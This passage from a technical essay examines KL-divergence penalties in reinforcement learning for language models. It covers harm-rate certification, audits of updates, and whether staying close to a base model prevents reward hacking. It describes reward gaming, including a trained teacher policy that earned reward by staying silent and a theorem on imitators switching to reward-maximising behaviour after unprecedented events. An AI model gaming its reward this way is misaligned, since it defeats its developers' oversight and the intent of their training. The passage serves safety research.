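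Many developers have reduced or dropped the KL penalty for tasks with checkable answers. *Magistral* (2025) removed it when training Mistral's reasoning models, and *GLM-5* (2026) removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert reports that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 used neither a penalty nor a reference policy. His own team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so their final recipe for terminal agents omits it. *Budget Internalization* (2026) omits the penalty from its main runs and tries weights of 0.001 and 0.01 only as variations.

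Some developers keep a KL penalty to help the model learn. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a Gemma model learned to write database queries. Without a penalty, its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and its accuracy soon levelled off. A penalty weight of 0.005 for the first 40 steps and 0.001 for the next 40 prevented this, after which the penalty was removed. But a penalty doesn't always preserve variety. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a weight of 0.001 hardly changed the share of problems the model solved in one attempt, but greatly reduced the share it solved within 128.

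According to Lambert, the concern in long agent tasks is now drift between the policy that generates responses and the one being trained, because that is where training first becomes unstable. He also considers checkable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. Limits on drift between the generating and trained policies reset with each update, so they don't limit D. *GLM-5* does use a KL-like objective in the final stage of training, to pull the model towards checkpoints from earlier stages and recover lost skills. Some of those checkpoints had already been through reinforcement learning without a penalty, so being close to them does not imply being close to the original model.

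A developer who drops the KL penalty can still measure the KL. Lambert shows a run with a penalty coefficient of zero in which the software still logged the KL, which rose and then fluctuated. Anyone who keeps the base policy's weights can also compute it later.

Even a perfectly efficient training method would exceed the small budgets on many prompts. Raising accuracy on a problem from 50% to 90% takes at least 0.37 nats, over 70 times the budget for keeping a 50% behaviour below 55%, and raising it from 10% to 100% takes 2.3 nats. A KL penalty would prevent such gains only if its weight were large compared with the reward. A weight of 0.001 on whole responses is far too small when the reward for a correct answer is 1.

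### Certifying a small update

To certify that an update cannot push a harm above 0.1%, a developer needs upper limits on the base rate and on D. If 30,000 responses from the base policy contain no harm, its harm rate is below 0.01% with 95% confidence, and the largest allowable D is 0.0014 nats. With 10,000 harmless responses, the largest allowable D falls to 0.0005 nats, and with 3,000 it is zero because the base rate itself could be 0.1%. A sample of 30,000 is likely to contain no harm only if the true base rate is well below 0.01%, since at exactly 0.01% it would contain at least one harmful response 95% of the time.

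Testing the updated model directly takes fewer samples and doesn't require knowing the KL. If 3,000 sampled responses are all harmless, the developer can conclude with the same confidence that the model's rate of harmful responses is below 0.1%. The certificate is therefore worthwhile mainly when one large evaluation of the base can serve for many updates, or when repeating the evaluation would be too expensive, for example because experts have to grade every response.

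An upper limit on D is harder to get because samples alone cannot rule out rare responses with enormous likelihood ratios. Building a cap into the policy avoids this problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) presents a policy network that takes a KL budget as an input and cannot exceed it. The paper's budgets of 10 and 20 nats per episode are far too large for a certificate, but a developer could give the same kind of network a smaller budget.

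Numerical noise may also matter at this scale. *LoGRA* lets the mismatch between its generation and training software use up to half of an update's budget. At the first update, that half is 0.0001 nats per token. Over 500 tokens it adds up to 0.05 nats, about 35 times the budget for the 0.01% harm. A developer would have to use the same software for measuring KL and for deployment, or count the mismatch as part of the shift from the base policy.

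The certificate has to use the prompts the model will receive in deployment, and D has to be the distance from the model the developer evaluated, not from the latest checkpoint. If an automatic grader is used to label outputs as harmful, the limit applies only to the grader's verdicts, not to harms it misses.

Knowing how much of the KL comes from a measured change can make the limit on a harmful behaviour much tighter. Suppose training raises accuracy on a problem from 50% to 90%, with a total KL of 0.40 nats. The change in accuracy accounts for 0.368 nats, which leaves only 0.032 nats for changes in the mix of responses within the correct and incorrect groups. If the harmful behaviour had a base rate of 0.01% in both groups, its rate after training could be at most 0.9%, compared with 7.1% if only the total KL were known. The limit is this much tighter only because the change in accuracy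 accounts for nearly all of the KL. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most of the KL seems to have come from changes that nobody was tracking.

### Choosing which behaviours to test again

If developers don't have time to repeat every evaluation after an update, the formula shift ≈ ρ·sd(f)·√(2D) can help them choose which to run first. Since √(2D) is the same for every feature, |ρ|·sd(f) ranks the features by the size of their predicted shifts, even before anyone knows how large the KL divergence D will be.

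This is the same as ranking them by the size of their covariance with the reward. Wang and colleagues recommend estimating the covariances for refusals, as well as for length and formatting, from about 16 responses per prompt when a reward model changes.

Wang and colleagues also applied this method to 13 earlier reward changes, such as length penalties and audits by a stronger judge. Ranking the changes by covariance closely matched ranking them by their effect on the gap between proxy and gold reward, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 at steps 50 to 150. For gold reward itself, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.51. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they designed this test, so it is weaker evidence than the forecasts they made before training.

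This ranking puts rare harms near the bottom. Suppose agreement has a base rate of 30%, a harm has a base rate of 0.01%, and responses with either behaviour have a mean reward half a standard deviation higher than responses without it. Then |ρ|·sd(f) is 0.105 for agreement and 0.00005 for the harm, although weak optimisation for the reward multiplies the odds of both by about the same factor. To rank rare harms by how much their odds will grow, the developer should divide |ρ| by sd(f) instead of multiplying. For a yes-or-no feature, |ρ|/sd(f) equals the gap in mean reward between responses with and without the feature, measured in standard deviations of the reward.

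Estimating that gap requires enough examples of the behaviour. The table gives the number of responses needed for a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, and the number of examples to expect in 3,200 responses (16 for each of 200 prompts).

| Base rate | Responses needed | Expected cases in 3,200 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 480 | 960 |
| 3% | 3,400 | 96 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 0.3 |

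A sample of 3,200 has a 73% chance of containing no case of the rarest harm. A developer can instead instruct a model to write harmful responses and compare their rewards with those of ordinary ones, as Shapira and colleagues did with sycophancy. These responses may differ from the harmful ones the base policy would write without that instruction, so the estimated difference in reward could be wrong.

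The ranking is a prediction because it assumes that training acts like a tilt towards the reward. Shared weights can break that assumption, and the correlations change as the policy moves, so a low-ranked behaviour may still shift a lot.

### Auditing a finished update

After training, a developer can look for shifts without generating new responses by scoring stored responses from the base policy under both models to get log L. A behaviour that correlates positively with log L has probably become more common. Lambert gives short code for this calculation but uses samples from the trained policy to estimate D, whereas checking for shifts this way requires samples from the base policy.

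For small updates, the covariance estimate takes far fewer samples than directly comparing behaviour counts in fresh responses from both models. The variance of the direct comparison is about 2·Var(f)/n, where n is the number of responses from each model. The variance of the covariance estimate is roughly χ²·Var(f)/n, which is close to 2D·Var(f)/n. The audit therefore needs about 1/D times fewer responses for the same precision, or 50 times fewer at 0.02 nats. It can also reuse one set of graded base responses for every later checkpoint.

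The advantage disappears for large updates because a few responses with high likelihood ratios dominate the estimate. At 6 nats, χ² is at least 402, so 10,000 base responses provide no more information than about 25 samples from the updated policy.

For a rare behaviour, the factor by which its rate has changed equals the average likelihood ratio L over the base responses that show it. If the base rate is 0.01%, finding 100 such responses takes about a million samples. If the sample contains none, an auditor cannot estimate the change from it.

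The sample of base responses would almost certainly miss the earlier one-in-a-billion exploit, even if the new policy uses it 1% of the time. The developer can still tell from the average of L that something is missing. This average is exactly 1 over all base responses but would be about 0.99 in the sample, because the other 1% of the new policy's probability lies on responses that the developer did not draw. With 10,000 responses and a χ² of 0.04 among ordinary responses, the standard error is 0.002, so a gap of 0.01 would be clear. The developer has to sample the new policy to find out what the missing responses are. At a rate of 1%, 300 responses have a 95% chance of including the exploit.

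The audit can only estimate changes in graded behaviours on sampled prompts, and correlations with log L give only a first-order estimate of the shift. Finding no suspicious correlation is therefore evidence that the update was harmless, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the harm the update could do.

### Closeness to the base as a safeguard

Many people also treat closeness to a base model as a looser reason to expect that training will not produce bizarre behaviour. A LessWrong post, *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, observes that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found unexpected ways to score highly, and that language models seem to do so less. It suggests that newer training methods help by limiting how much action probabilities change. A model that has learned to carry someone out of a burning building through the front door would then be unlikely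 to blow up the building to get them out faster, unless similar strategies had worked for it before.

The arithmetic supports this for extremely unlikely actions. If the base policy would choose the explosion once in a billion responses, making it certain takes a KL divergence of 20.7 nats, and a policy limited to 0.1 nats could choose it at most 0.7% of the time. An unrestricted optimiser could choose it every time. But many of the methods in the post's history limit only the change in each update, and these changes can accumulate. The post also acknowledges that limiting changes in outcomes rather than actions would be ideal.

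A given KL divergence limits how often responses follow a harmful plan in exactly the same way as it limits how often they contain a particular phrase, because both are yes-or-no features of a response. The argument in one reply to the post, that the KL penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, is therefore mathematically wrong. Its example is a model that writes long, beautiful paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking.

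The reply is stronger in practice, because the KL of a change doesn't depend on how much the change matters. *Sparse but Critical* recovered the accuracy gain from reinforcement learning by inserting a small share of the trained model's token choices into the base model's solutions, and removed the gain by inserting a similar number of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that training changed the policy most at the start of a response, where it made certain first words more likely. When the researchers forced a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to begin with such words, reinforcement learning added little further accuracy.

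If a harmful plan starts with an opening that the base policy uses 1% of the time, making that opening certain requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The KL targets of early RLHF were higher than this, and many current runs probably exceed it too. Under a limit of 0.005 nats, the opening's rate could rise only to 2.1%. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the size of the KL limit, and the limits used in ordinary training are too loose to protect against a change of plan.

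#### When unwanted behaviour is simple

Cohen and colleagues argue that this weakness will persist as base models improve. They consider a base model that learns to imitate people the developers trust. Even if those people would never do something, a careful imitator has to give it some probability in a new situation, because what they would do there is uncertain. Training can then increase that probability. The resulting policy may have a small KL divergence from the imitator but an infinite one from the people being imitated.

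The proof uses an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computer program as an explanation of the data, with more weight on shorter programs. Any program that fits the data has a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then maximises the reward. The variant fits the data equally well because the event hasn't occurred yet. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the imitator gives these variants a total probability of about 2^−Δ, so switching to them takes a KL divergence of roughly 0.69·Δ nats. A switch that takes 30 bits to describe would therefore need about 21 nats, however safe the people being imitated were.

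More data makes the simplest unprecedented event harder to describe, which raises the KL divergence needed to shift the behaviour. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so a developer could not safely relax the KL limit much just because the base policy had seen more data.

The paper tests part of its argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and a trained policy played a teacher, who received a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a KL limit of 20 nats for the episode, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns, and continuing the silence added almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher only partly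 established this pattern.

GPT-3.5 picked the base model's transcript over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. Lengthening the conversation without raising the total KL budget lowered the KL per token but did not make silence less frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL instead of the KL per token.

The experiment shows that training can exploit a simple pattern, but it does not test the theorem's most worrying case. The silent teacher was unhelpful rather than dangerous, Mixtral is not an ideal imitator, and the researchers dropped one of the four 10-nat runs because its policy had not learned to earn enough reward. The theory also assumes that a behaviour is simple because it maximises the reward, and the researchers acknowledge that this was not why silence was simple.

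#### Replies and remedies

Training may never find a policy that maximises reward at a low KL, even if one exists. In the forgetting experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, reinforcement learning tended towards solutions close to the original model even without a KL penalty, which they attribute to its learning from the model's own samples. The KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy task and 71% in language models. However, they define it as KL(P‖Q), the reverse of D, so their results do not give values for the bounds.

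Kwa and colleagues doubt that the KL penalty explains why RLHF has worked despite imperfect rewards. They prove that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no maximum, then weakening the penalty so that the policy moves further from the base can increase true quality without limit. But they note that errors in practice probably aren't independent of quality, so the result is no reason to abandon the penalty.

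Cohen and colleagues would change the base policy rather than replace KL with total variation, which they show behaves worse. A policy optimised under a limit on total variation increases the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, even when the base is perfectly trustworthy. Their proposed base is a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people assigns to it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, a policy within a given KL of this imitator is also within that KL of the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a small set of models as a substitute where failure could be catastrophic.

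A more practical option is to apply the KL penalty to safety-relevant prompts instead of only to the training task. The penalty then directly discourages changes to the behaviour the developer wants to preserve, although the model may still change on safety prompts outside the chosen set. *Selective Generalization* includes this approach among seven methods for teaching a model new skills without making it less aligned elsewhere.

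The bounds don't help if the base already misbehaves, because a model that stays close to a base with a harm rate of 5% will keep a harm rate near 5%. Real training can also make an existing fault more common. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, the ideal tilt would have left the share of wrong answers among accepted ones at about 13%. When all problems shared one accepted wrong answer, training at three times the selected learning rate raised that share in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.
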